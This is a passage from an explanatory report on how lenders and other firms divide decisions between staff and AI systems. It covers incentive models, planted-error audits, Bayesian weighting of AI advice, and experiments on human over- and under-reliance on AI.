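In the model, automated tasks produce the same output whatever the policy, so the policy affects output less in a highly automated region. Head office should therefore automate the mining region if it sets the policy itself, because the manager's information then matters less. If it lets the manager decide, it should automate the home region to limit the harm from his bias.

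Head office should always decide if w is at most 0.6, and the manager should always decide if w is at least about 0.697. Between those values, head office should decide once the firm can automate a share of one region's tasks equal to 5(w − 0.6)/w², which is about 59% at w = 0.65. More automation therefore favours central control, even though the manager's own job has not been automated.

The conclusion depends on automation making output much less sensitive to the policy. An AI that processes applications faster would not have this effect if its results still depended on the credit policy. Dogan and colleagues don't test the model on data. In their model, automation and incentive pay are substitutes, so a firm that can automate more has less reason to pay its manager to care about the other division.

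### Pay, limits on overrides and audits

Paying the officer a bonus can work better than giving the AI authority if the lender can tell afterwards which loan was best for it. When α is 0.5, the officer's favourite loan is worth $1,000 to him and the lender's favourite is worth $300, so a bonus of just over $700 whenever the lender's favourite goes out makes him willing to choose it. If he keeps the final say, his effort is 0.70, he or the AI finds the right loan 79% of the time, and the lender earns about $7,350 after paying the bonus. Without the bonus, the lender would earn $5,450 under AI authority. If the AI decides and the officer gets the bonus only for his own proposals, the lender earns about $7,560, so it matters much less who decides once the bonus has offset the officer's favouritism.

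The lender needs the officer because it doesn't know which loan is best, so it has to base the officer's pay on something it can measure. The British examiners show what can happen when that measure is short-run default. Long-run profit is a better basis for a bonus, but the officer may have left before anyone can calculate it.

Limiting overrides is simpler. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might cap the number of exceptions, especially for managers who make many, though they warn that this could demoralise people. A cap reduces the number of overrides but may not remove the worst ones. Suppose an officer makes 30 overrides a year. Ten are based on knowledge and gain the lender $6,000 each, while 20 are favours that cost it $4,000 each, for a net loss of $20,000. If the lender allows him only ten, it gains $60,000 if he keeps the informed ones and loses $40,000 if he keeps favours.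 Requiring evidence for each override would discourage favours more directly, but it would also block some overrides based on things he knows but can't prove.

Auditors can look for the damage afterwards if they compare the right applicants by the right measure. Dobbie and colleagues found much less bias when they simply compared borrowers instead of isolating the marginal ones, and an audit based on short-run default would have shown no bias among the examiners. A lender that rotates applications among its officers could repeat their test, but it would need many loans and several years of repayments.

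The lender should audit its AI in the same way. It can also test the AI before making any loans, by running the same application twice with only the owner's nationality changed. A human officer who has seen the first version can't judge the second independently. The test will miss prejudice that the AI applies through something correlated with nationality, such as the owner's address, so the lender still needs to compare how profitable the marginal applicants from each group turn out to be.

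## Deciding how reliable the AI should be

The calculations so far took the AI's capability, E, as given, but a lender has some control over it. The lender can buy a stronger model, pay for better training data, or switch off some of the recommendations the AI can make. Athey and colleagues show that the best available AI can be the wrong choice even if it costs nothing extra, because the officer may respond to a better AI by learning less, and the lender may lose more from that than it gains from the better AI.

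### How the lender's payoff changes with reliability

When E rises, the lender's payoff changes at the following rates. The "fall in effort" is how much e drops per unit increase in E.

- Under human authority: (1 − e)B − (α − E)B × (fall in effort).
- Under AI authority: (1 − αe)B − α(1 − E)B × (fall in effort).

The first term in each line is the direct gain. When the officer decides, a better AI helps on applications where he has learned nothing. When the AI decides, its extra successes give the lender B instead of the αeB it could expect from the officer. The second term is the loss from crowding out. When the officer decides, each time he fails to learn, the lender loses αB but can fall back on the AI's suggestion, which is worth EB on average. If E is at least α, the suggestion makes up the whole loss, and a better AI can't leave the lender worse off.

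With the quadratic cost of effort used before, the fall in effort is βb under human authority and b under AI authority. As long as b is at most 1, it is also the probability that an officer without AI learns what he needs. The table gives the lender's payoff per application when B is $10,000, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3.

| E | Officer decides, b = 1 | AI decides, b = 1 | Officer decides, b = 0.6 | AI decides, b = 0.6 |
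|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | $9,000 | $9,000 | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| 0.3 | $8,460 | $7,410 | $6,276 | $5,646 |
| 0.6 | $8,460 | $7,440 | $7,476 | $6,864 |
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $9,090 | $9,000 | $9,054 |
| 1.0 | $9,300 | $10,000 | $9,580 | $10,000 |

If b is 1 and the officer decides, introducing an AI with E at 0.3 costs the lender $540 per application. Doubling the AI's capability recovers none of that loss, and the payoff returns to $9,000 only when E reaches 0.9. If b is 0.6, every improvement in the AI helps. The AI therefore does harm only if the officer would have learned nearly everything without it.

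With quadratic costs, an AI with low reliability is worse than none under human authority only if αβb exceeds 1 − b, and under AI authority only if αb exceeds one half. In this example, b must be above 0.79 when the officer decides and above 0.56 when the AI does. Since α and β can't exceed 1, neither condition can hold unless the officer, working alone, would find out what he needs on more than half of all applications. In this version of the model, a lender whose officers fall short of that has no reason to limit its AI's reliability.

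The table also shows that as E increases, the payoff either never falls or falls first and then rises. A lender that can choose any E up to some technical limit should therefore use either its best AI or none. When b is 1, it should leave the officer to work alone until it can get an AI with E of about 0.89, and then let that AI decide.

Deliberately limiting the AI's reliability makes sense only if the officer's effort holds steady at first and then drops as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose b is 2, meaning the officer cares about getting his favourite loan twice as much as he must to learn everything unaided. Under AI authority, he keeps learning everything until E passes 0.5, then starts to slacken. The lender's AI could reach an E of 0.7.

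| Arrangement | Officer's effort (e) | Lender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides | 1.0 | $9,000 |
| AI decides, E = 0.7 | 0.6 | $8,620 |
| AI decides, E = 0.5 | 1.0 | $9,500 |

The lender gains $880 per application by having the AI resolve only 50% of applications instead of the 70% it could. But if the available AI has an E above about 0.94, the lender does better to have it resolve as many applications as it can.

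### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who has authority and whether the principal wants a better or worse AI.

| Type | Who decides | What the lender wants | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The AI | The best AI available | E is close to 1 and the AI has the lender's aims |
| Augmentation | The officer | The best AI available | E is low, α is high, and effort responds little to the AI |
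| Unreliable | The AI | A lower E than it could have | α is low compared with E, but the officer's effort still matters and responds strongly |
| Antagonistic | The officer | An AI whose suggestions the officer dislikes | E is low, α is high, and effort responds strongly |

With the officer whose b is 0.6, augmentation is best until E reaches about 0.88, and replacement is best after that. With the officer whose b is 2, an unreliable AI is best. His example shows that α needn't be very low for this, because he works equally hard whoever decides.

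Antagonistic AI is the oddest of the four. An officer with the final say uses the AI's suggestion only when he has learned nothing himself, so the worse that suggestion is for him, the more he gains by being informed. In Miller's article, Athey explains that people try harder when they would dislike what happens if they don't pay attention.

Suppose b is 0.9 and E is 0.3, with α and β as before. The lender earns $8,100 without AI. An AI that recommends the lender's favourite loan lowers the officer's effort to 0.82 and the lender's payoff to about $7,910. If the lender instead has the AI recommend a different loan worth 80% of B to the lender and almost nothing to the officer, perhaps because it earns him no bonus, his effort goes back up to 0.90. The lender then earns about $8,340, more than with no AI or with one that recommends the lender's favourite loan.

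In general, if the biased suggestion is worth α′B to the lender and β′b to the officer, a small amount of bias benefits the lender when b(β − β′)(α − E) is greater than (1 − e)(1 − α′). The left side is the value of the officer's extra effort, and the right side is the loss from worse suggestions when the officer has learned nothing. The 2020 paper prints a different right-hand side, which doesn't follow from its own payoffs. Bias has no such effect under AI authority, because the officer's work then matters only when the AI has failed.

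Antagonism can at most restore the effort the officer would have made without AI, because he can always refuse a loan that would leave him worse off than making none. It also helps only if the lender wants what the officer will find. In Athey's example, a firm's managers prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI could provoke them into reading every application, but they would be looking for reasons to hire the same people as before.

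In this model, running the AI first and sending the officer only the unresolved applications is always at least as good for the lender as using a weakened or biased AI, provided the AI can tell when it has failed. This order would earn the lender $9,700 in the example of the unreliable AI and $8,670 in the example of the antagonistic one. The case for weakening or biasing the AI, like the argument for human authority, therefore applies mainly to work that can't wait for the AI.

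The model also treats the officer's saved effort as lost. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, let workers use it on more projects instead. A better AI then always raises joint output if the workers know how good it is. If they overrate it, they can cut their effort per project so far that a better AI lowers total output. A lender whose officers have a queue of applications is probably closer to this model. It should worry less about the AI being too good than about officers overrating it.

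### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on the subject comes from a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skill, and he told the recruiters to judge only that skill, so he knew the right answer for each applicant. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

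He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI roughly how often it was right. The recruiters judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI, and learned after each of these whether they had been correct. Only the last 32 applications counted. After dropping 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 decisions.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
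|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| How often they followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concluded that better AI can make people less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. The one-point gap in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). He had also preregistered a ten-point measure that took account of how confident recruiters were, and the 75% group did better on it (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The difference in time is much clearer, although the recruiters did not click on significantly more parts of the applications. The benefit of the worse AI came mainly from experienced recruiters.

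In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Collins (2024) points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have beaten both groups on its own. Recruiters who had it overrode it often enough to lose more than ten points of accuracy, so on this task less attention would have made them more accurate. Recruiters with good AI did slightly better than those with none, although Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins also quotes, reports that they did worse.

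Collins doubts that the AI's accuracy caused even the difference in time, because the descriptions of the two systems differed in several other ways. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters also had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because in eight practice cases an AI that is 85% accurate makes about one mistake and one that is 75% accurate makes two.

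Collins asked for a replication that varied the wording separately, but there still seems to be none. The algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about current AI. Later work on other tasks gives little support for weakening an AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which crowding out occurred but was too weak to justify hiding predictions.

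People may also be slow to notice when an AI becomes unreliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a game in which the AI's advice got much worse partway through. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, were as good as before. The game tested a sudden drop in quality rather than steady, announced unreliability, but a lender that relies on bad advice to make its officers more alert should expect to lose money on a good deal of it before they react.

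### Paying people to check a good AI

A lender can pay its officers to think for themselves instead of making the AI worse. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for each correct answer that a person works out independently. If the bonus equals the cost of the work divided by the person's chance of being right, he will do the work exactly when he is more accurate than the AI. The officer in the earlier example is right 95% of the time, against the AI's 92%, and wants at least $30 to study a file. A bonus of about $32 for each such answer is enough to get him to study it, instead of a $1,000 difference in pay between right and wrong decisions.

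Having the officer study the file costs the lender about $30 and improves accuracy by three percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than $1,000. When a mistake would cost less than that, the lender should want the officer to accept the AI's answer without studying the file.

The same paper tested two versions of the bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each picture they classified correctly. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to classify it themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to classify it themselves and the AI had low confidence.

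| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where AI confidence is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

There is solid evidence that both bonuses greatly reduced direct reliance on the AI. But some of the reduction wasn't real, because people pretended to solve pictures to collect the bonuses. One participant wrote that they did this even when "the AI's recommendation was correct".

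The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point, or 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between groups of 60 would not normally be distinguishable from chance, but the paper reports it as significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise scores. On pictures where people tend to beat the AI, accuracy rose by about 7.5 points, which is encouraging but uncertain. People with the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by pictures completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A lender with a fixed number of applications would care about accuracy, while one with a long queue would care about the total number of correct answers.

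Raising the stakes may help too. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had to see an AI's advice overrode it more often and were right more often when money depended on the answer.

A loan officer could fake independent work as easily as the participants did. The lender would have to record his answer before he saw the AI's, and would need to know how confident the AI was and whether that confidence was justified. The lender would also have to wait years to learn whether many of his overrides were correct.

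### Planting errors and withholding predictions

The human-AI contracting paradox described earlier affects every scheme that pays only for accurate final answers, including random spot checks and bonuses for hitting a target. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any such scheme, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

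Their remedy is for the organisation to plant errors. On a small share of randomly chosen tasks, it shows an AI answer that it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. A person who can't tell which tasks these are has to check every answer. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, and no longer on how many the AI makes.

Suppose the lender wants the officer to catch 80% of the AI's errors, and checking a file well enough to catch an error with probability p costs him $20p² in effort. The lender can either pay him for every correct file, or plant errors in 5% of files and pay him $640 for each planted error he finds.

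| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct file | Average bonus per file with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $400 | $25.60 |
| 1% | $3,200 | $25.60 |
| 0.1% | $32,000 | $25.60 |

The amounts in the middle column are so large because the lender can't fine the officer thousands of dollars for missing an error and has to offer him that much for every correct file instead. With planted errors, the cost stays the same as the AI improves, but the benefit still shrinks. If each real error would cost the lender $90,000, the bonus is worth paying as long as the AI makes a mistake in at least one file in about 2,800. If mistakes are rarer than that, the lender should stop asking for checks.

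Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data with simulated workers, so it is still unclear how real people would behave. Officers might learn to recognise invented errors, so the researchers suggest reusing real AI mistakes that someone later corrected. The lender must also make sure a planted error never reaches a client.

The effect of withholding some of the AI's suggestions depends on whether the officer knows in advance which ones will be missing. If the lender hides half of them at random and he finds out only after doing his work, the effect is the same as halving E. For an officer with b at 1 and the final say, cutting E from 0.6 to 0.3 gains nothing, as the first table shows. If the lender tells him beforehand which half of the applications will have no suggestion, he learns everything about those, and the lender's average payoff rises from $8,460 to $8,730. The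 Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative gives similar advice in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, based on Bastani and Cachon's work. It says firms gain when an AI's weak spots are predictable, because people then know where to look.

The AI can also show its evidence without giving a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this was the most useful form of help for people rating answers, but it stopped helping once their unaided accuracy had improved from 75% to 83%. A new officer might therefore benefit from a list of the figures that look wrong in a firm's accounts, and need it less later.

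### Liability, competition and honesty with staff

A lender that weakens its AI creates a record of having done so. In the example with b at 2, it could argue that clients were better off on average, because nobody learned anything on 12% of applications with E at 0.7 and on none with E at 0.5. But a client with an unsuitable loan will argue that the stronger AI might have found him a better one. The lender's argument would be much harder to make where mistakes injure people. A hospital that switched off some of its AI's warnings to keep radiologists alert would have to explain that decision to a patient whose tumour they missed.

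Competition makes a weakened AI hard to sustain. A rival that lets an AI with an E of 0.95 decide earns at least $9,500 per application even if its officers do nothing, which is as much as the lender earned with the weakened AI and an officer working as hard as possible. The lender also may not control which AI its officers use. An officer who gets poor suggestions at work can paste a firm's accounts into another company's system, and the lender then loses both the officer's effort and the client's confidentiality. AI is improving quickly, so it may soon pass through any range of E in which weakening it is profitable.

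The model assumes that the officer knows E, so it doesn't require the lender to deceive him, but the lender could earn more by understating E. Suppose the AI decides, b is 1 and E is 0.6. If the officer believes that E is only 0.3, his effort is 0.70 instead of 0.40, and the lender earns $8,520 instead of $7,440. Actually using the weaker AI would earn it $7,410. In other models, Dell'Acqua proves that people who underrate an AI make better joint decisions with it, and Qi and Wang find that a firm can profit when its workers underrate the AI, because they then put more effort into each project.

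Dell'Acqua's proof assumes that anyone who makes an effort gets the right answer, so distrust never leads a person to overrule a correct AI. The recruiters in his own study often did overrule a correct AI. Even those who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in about 15% of cases, and they were right 85% of the time. If the lender tells a loan officer with the final say that a good AI is poor, he will probably make the same mistake. He will also see the AI's results over time, and once he works out that the lender misled him, he has little reason to believe what the lender says about the next system.

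Planted errors involve a milder kind of concealment. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which staff know how often the errors occur and what they earn for finding one, but not which files contain them. They recommend fair wages and transparent rules for these staff. A lender could also agree with its officers beforehand that if they miss a planted error, they lose only the bonus and it won't count against them in a review.

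## Testing whether people give AI predictions the right weight

A loan officer who works hard and shares the lender's goals can still use the AI's advice badly. He may dismiss a warning he should have heeded, or act on one that only repeats what he already knew. A lender has to know what its officers should have concluded before it can tell which mistakes they make.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

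The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. Suppose 4% of applicants default, so the odds of default are 1 to 24. On his visit, the officer sees idle machines, which are twice as common at firms that later default as at firms that repay. This doubles the odds to 2 to 24, a 7.7% chance of default. The AI then reports late tax payments, which are also twice as common at firms that default. If the two warnings are independent among firms that default and among firms that repay, the odds double again to 4 to 24, a 14.3% chance. With the costs used earlier, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, so the two warnings together justify a refusal, though neither would alone.

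The general rule is

odds after both = starting odds × factor for the officer's evidence × factor for the AI's evidence.

Each factor is the evidence's frequency among firms that default divided by its frequency among firms that repay. If the AI gives a probability, the officer can find its factor by converting the probability to odds and dividing by the starting odds. A probability of 7.7% is odds of 1 to 12, twice the starting odds, so the factor is two. This works only if the AI is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 7.7% of the firms it rates at 7.7% default.

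The rule changes when the officer and the AI draw on the same evidence. Suppose the AI's warning comes from falling electricity bills. Idle machines use little electricity, so the warning adds almost nothing to what the officer already knows. Among firms with idle machines, those that repay are about as likely to have low bills as those that default, so the AI's factor is close to one. The chance of default stays near 7.7%, and the lender should make the loan. An officer who counts the same fact twice will refuse the loan, and the lender will forgo an expected profit of about $2,300.

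Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Say the officer notices a drop in sales in the accounts and puts the chance of default at 30%, while the AI puts it at 12%. Since 12% is three times the average, he will raise his estimate to 58% if he treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence. But if the AI has all the information he has and more, its 12% already takes the drop in sales into account, and he should lower his estimate to 12%.

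### Four departures from the rule

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe what people actually do by adding two weights to the rule:

odds after both = (own odds)^(own weight) × (AI's factor)^(AI weight).

The person's own odds already include the starting odds. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives their own odds and the AI's factor a weight of one each, and adjusts the AI's factor for any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when people give the AI's factor less weight than their own odds, and automation bias when they give it more. Two other errors are overconfidence, which means reading too much into one's own evidence, and treating overlapping evidence as independent.

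Too little trust in the AI and too much confidence in oneself can lead to the same estimate. Suppose the officer finds a full order book, which is three times as common at sound firms, while the AI gives a warning with a factor of six. The odds should be 2 to 24, or 7.7%. An officer who gives the AI's warning a factor of only two arrives at 2.7%. An officer who correctly uses six for the warning but treats the order book as nine times as common at sound firms also arrives at 2.7%. Seeing the AI's track record might help the first officer, but the second needs to see the track record of his own judgments.

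The errors also differ in the harm they can do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a person gives the AI too little weight and makes no other mistake, its advice never makes his decisions worse. He adjusts his estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Someone who gives the AI too much weight can adjust too far, and someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and his own can also adjust in the wrong direction. If a lender finds that AI advice makes its loan officers' decisions worse on some cases, giving the AI too little weight can't be the whole explanation.

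### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists for these errors by having them diagnose old cases drawn from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so it lacked the clinical history. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

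| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI and then with it |

The first design had the most participants, but only the other two let the researchers compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without AI. The two-week gap gave the radiologists time to forget the case.

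Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

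The gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, the researchers fitted several versions of the two-weight formula to the estimates from the second and third designs. In the best-fitting version, the own weight was 0.88 and the AI weight was 0.26. At that AI weight, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by about 1.4, so an estimate of 5% rises to 7% instead of 17%. In this version, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

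The second error accounts for the harm. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, as with the officer who went from 30% to 58%. AI advice increased the average error in those cases by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction but not far enough, and AI advice reduced the error in those cases by 0.095.

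Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists were slightly slower when they saw the prediction, and where it improved their diagnosis, the AI alone usually did better still. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

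That conclusion depends on how people used a particular tool after a short introduction. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. The estimated weights are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI. The cause of under-response may also vary by task. In a later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues traced it almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence.

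Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to study which radiologists benefit from AI. He measured each radiologist's accuracy without AI and the gap between that accuracy and their average confidence. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their performance gained more. Both effects are modest, since a one-standard-deviation difference in either trait was associated with a difference of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain. The result for confidence weakened under some other ways of measuring it.

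### How much overlap makes advice harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows when double counting outweighs the value of AI advice. In the model, a person estimates a number, such as a firm's profit next year. He knows how reliable his own evidence and the AI's are, and his only mistake is to treat the two as independent.

The model measures information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. K is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H that of the officer's evidence and A that of the AI's. The overlap q is the share of the AI's evidence that the officer already has (Amin and colleagues call it λ). The expected squared errors are

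- 1/(K + H) for the officer alone;
- 1/(K + A) for the AI alone;
- 1/T + 2qA/T² for the officer with AI advice, where T = K + H + A.

The term 2qA/T² is the penalty for overlap. The next table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when K and H are both 1.

| Overlap (q) | Officer alone | Officer with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | A below 1.71 | A above 1.71 |
| 0.6 | A below 0.40 | A from 0.40 to 1.21 | A above 1.21 |
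| 0.9 | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

If the officer already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, its advice always improves on his unaided estimate, which Amin and colleagues call augmentation. With more overlap, a weak AI makes his estimate worse (impairment), and its advice helps only when A exceeds (K + H)(2q − 1). Once q exceeds 1/2 + H/(2(K + H)), which is 0.75 here, having the officer use the AI is never the best choice. The lender should instead let him work alone until the AI's evidence is better than his, and then automate the decision.

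An officer who combined the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. Automation is the better choice in this model only because the officer combines the evidence incorrectly and doesn't learn from his mistake. The model ignores the cost of his time, and including it would make automation the better choice sooner.

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as it keeps using the same kind of data. An officer who works from the accounts overlaps a lot with an AI that reads them, while one who visits workshops overlaps less. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss. Nobody has yet used their method to measure the overlap in a real workplace.

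In the model, correcting only one of an officer's two errors can increase his expected error. Suppose q is 0.6 and A is 0.8. An officer who double counts the evidence he shares with the AI, and gives the AI's evidence full weight, has an expected error of 0.480. If he counts the AI's evidence at half its true precision, his expected error falls to 0.465, close to the best possible 0.459, because his distrust partly offsets his double counting. A lender that taught him to trust the AI more, without showing him which evidence he and the AI share, would make him less accurate.

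### Fear of overruling the AI

An officer may also estimate the risk correctly and still make the wrong decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss if he goes against a recommendation and is wrong. He might fear an audit, or the recommendation might feel like the default, so he feels worse about a mistake made by departing from it.

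Suppose the officer's manager questions him about every default on a loan that the AI advised against, and he dislikes this as much as losing the lender another $60,000. When the AI recommends refusal, he now refuses any firm whose risk of default is above 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000 + 60,000) = 6.25%, instead of 10%. If he puts a firm's risk at 8% after taking everything into account, he turns it down, and the lender gives up an expected profit of $2,000.

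Fear of blame will mostly push loan officers towards refusing, since the lender rarely learns how refused firms would have done. In principle, the same fear could also make officers approve too many loans that the AI recommends.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this fear can make decisions worse but never better, because it keeps people from using what they know and the AI doesn't. It can make any recommendation worse than none. The best recommendation may therefore differ from the choice the AI would make if it decided alone. If officers are afraid to overrule a refusal, the AI should recommend refusal less often and make no recommendation when it is unsure. A risk score doesn't avoid the problem, because people read a high score as advice to refuse.

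### Leaning too far each way

Researchers had noticed disappointing results from human-AI teams before these models appeared. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. A person with AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, so some commentators were wrong to infer from this average that the combination was worse than either one. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked best where people already outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. Most of the experiments used systems that are now obsolete, so the average is a poor guide to any current tool.

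More recent trials, many of them in medicine, show that people sometimes give AI predictions too much weight and sometimes too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The review reports a median score of 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the possible gain.

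Doctors did better in the trial reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues report two rates that distinguish good reliance from bad.

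| | All cases | A cited source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 64.3% | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 64.6% | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Doctors accepted both good and bad AI advice more often when the sources seemed to support it. When the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged whether the sources were supportive, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

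The published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The doctors were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They would have reached 94% if they had taken all its correct advice and rejected its errors whenever their own answer was right. They trusted the AI too little overall, but too much when a wrong answer looked well supported.

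The clearest case of excessive trust comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. A 30% error rate straight after a perfect start is an unusually harsh test, so such large drops may be rare in practice.

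People's reliance also changes as they get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as they read more than 100,000 real scans with an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half and others almost none. The decline could mean the radiologists had learned how good the AI was or had stopped checking, and we can't tell which from agreement rates. Patient mortality did not change.

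Together, these studies suggest that people tend to underuse AI when they already have a firm view and the AI is better than they are. They tend to overuse it when they are inexperienced, when it has recently been right, or when its wrong answers come with convincing support. Telling people to trust the AI more, or less, will therefore correct some errors and cause others.

### Running the test on an organisation's own staff

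A lender can adapt these methods to test whether its loan officers give the AI's predictions the right weight. It needs past applications with known outcomes, preferably loans made after the AI's training data ended, so that the AI can't have learned the results. The files should include the notes and photographs from any visit. The test has four steps.

1. Each officer estimates the chance of default without the AI and says whether he would lend.
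2. He does the same with the AI's assessment, either on different files chosen at random or on the same files at least two weeks later.
3. The lender works out the best estimate that anyone could make from the officer's unaided estimate and the AI's assessment together.
4. It compares that figure with the estimate the officer gave with the AI's help.

For the third step, an analyst can use logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities, to predict default from the log odds of the two estimates. The fitted formula allows for overlap, because it gives the AI little weight if its assessments add little to the officers'. If the formula raises an unaided estimate from 5% to 12% for a certain kind of file, but officers raise it only to 7%, they are giving the AI too little weight. If the formula lowers the estimate and officers raise it, they are probably counting shared evidence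 twice.

A lender should have half its officers start with the AI and half without it, because practice could distort the comparison if every officer worked without the AI first. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has this weakness, because its 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing an AI's answers, all on one day.

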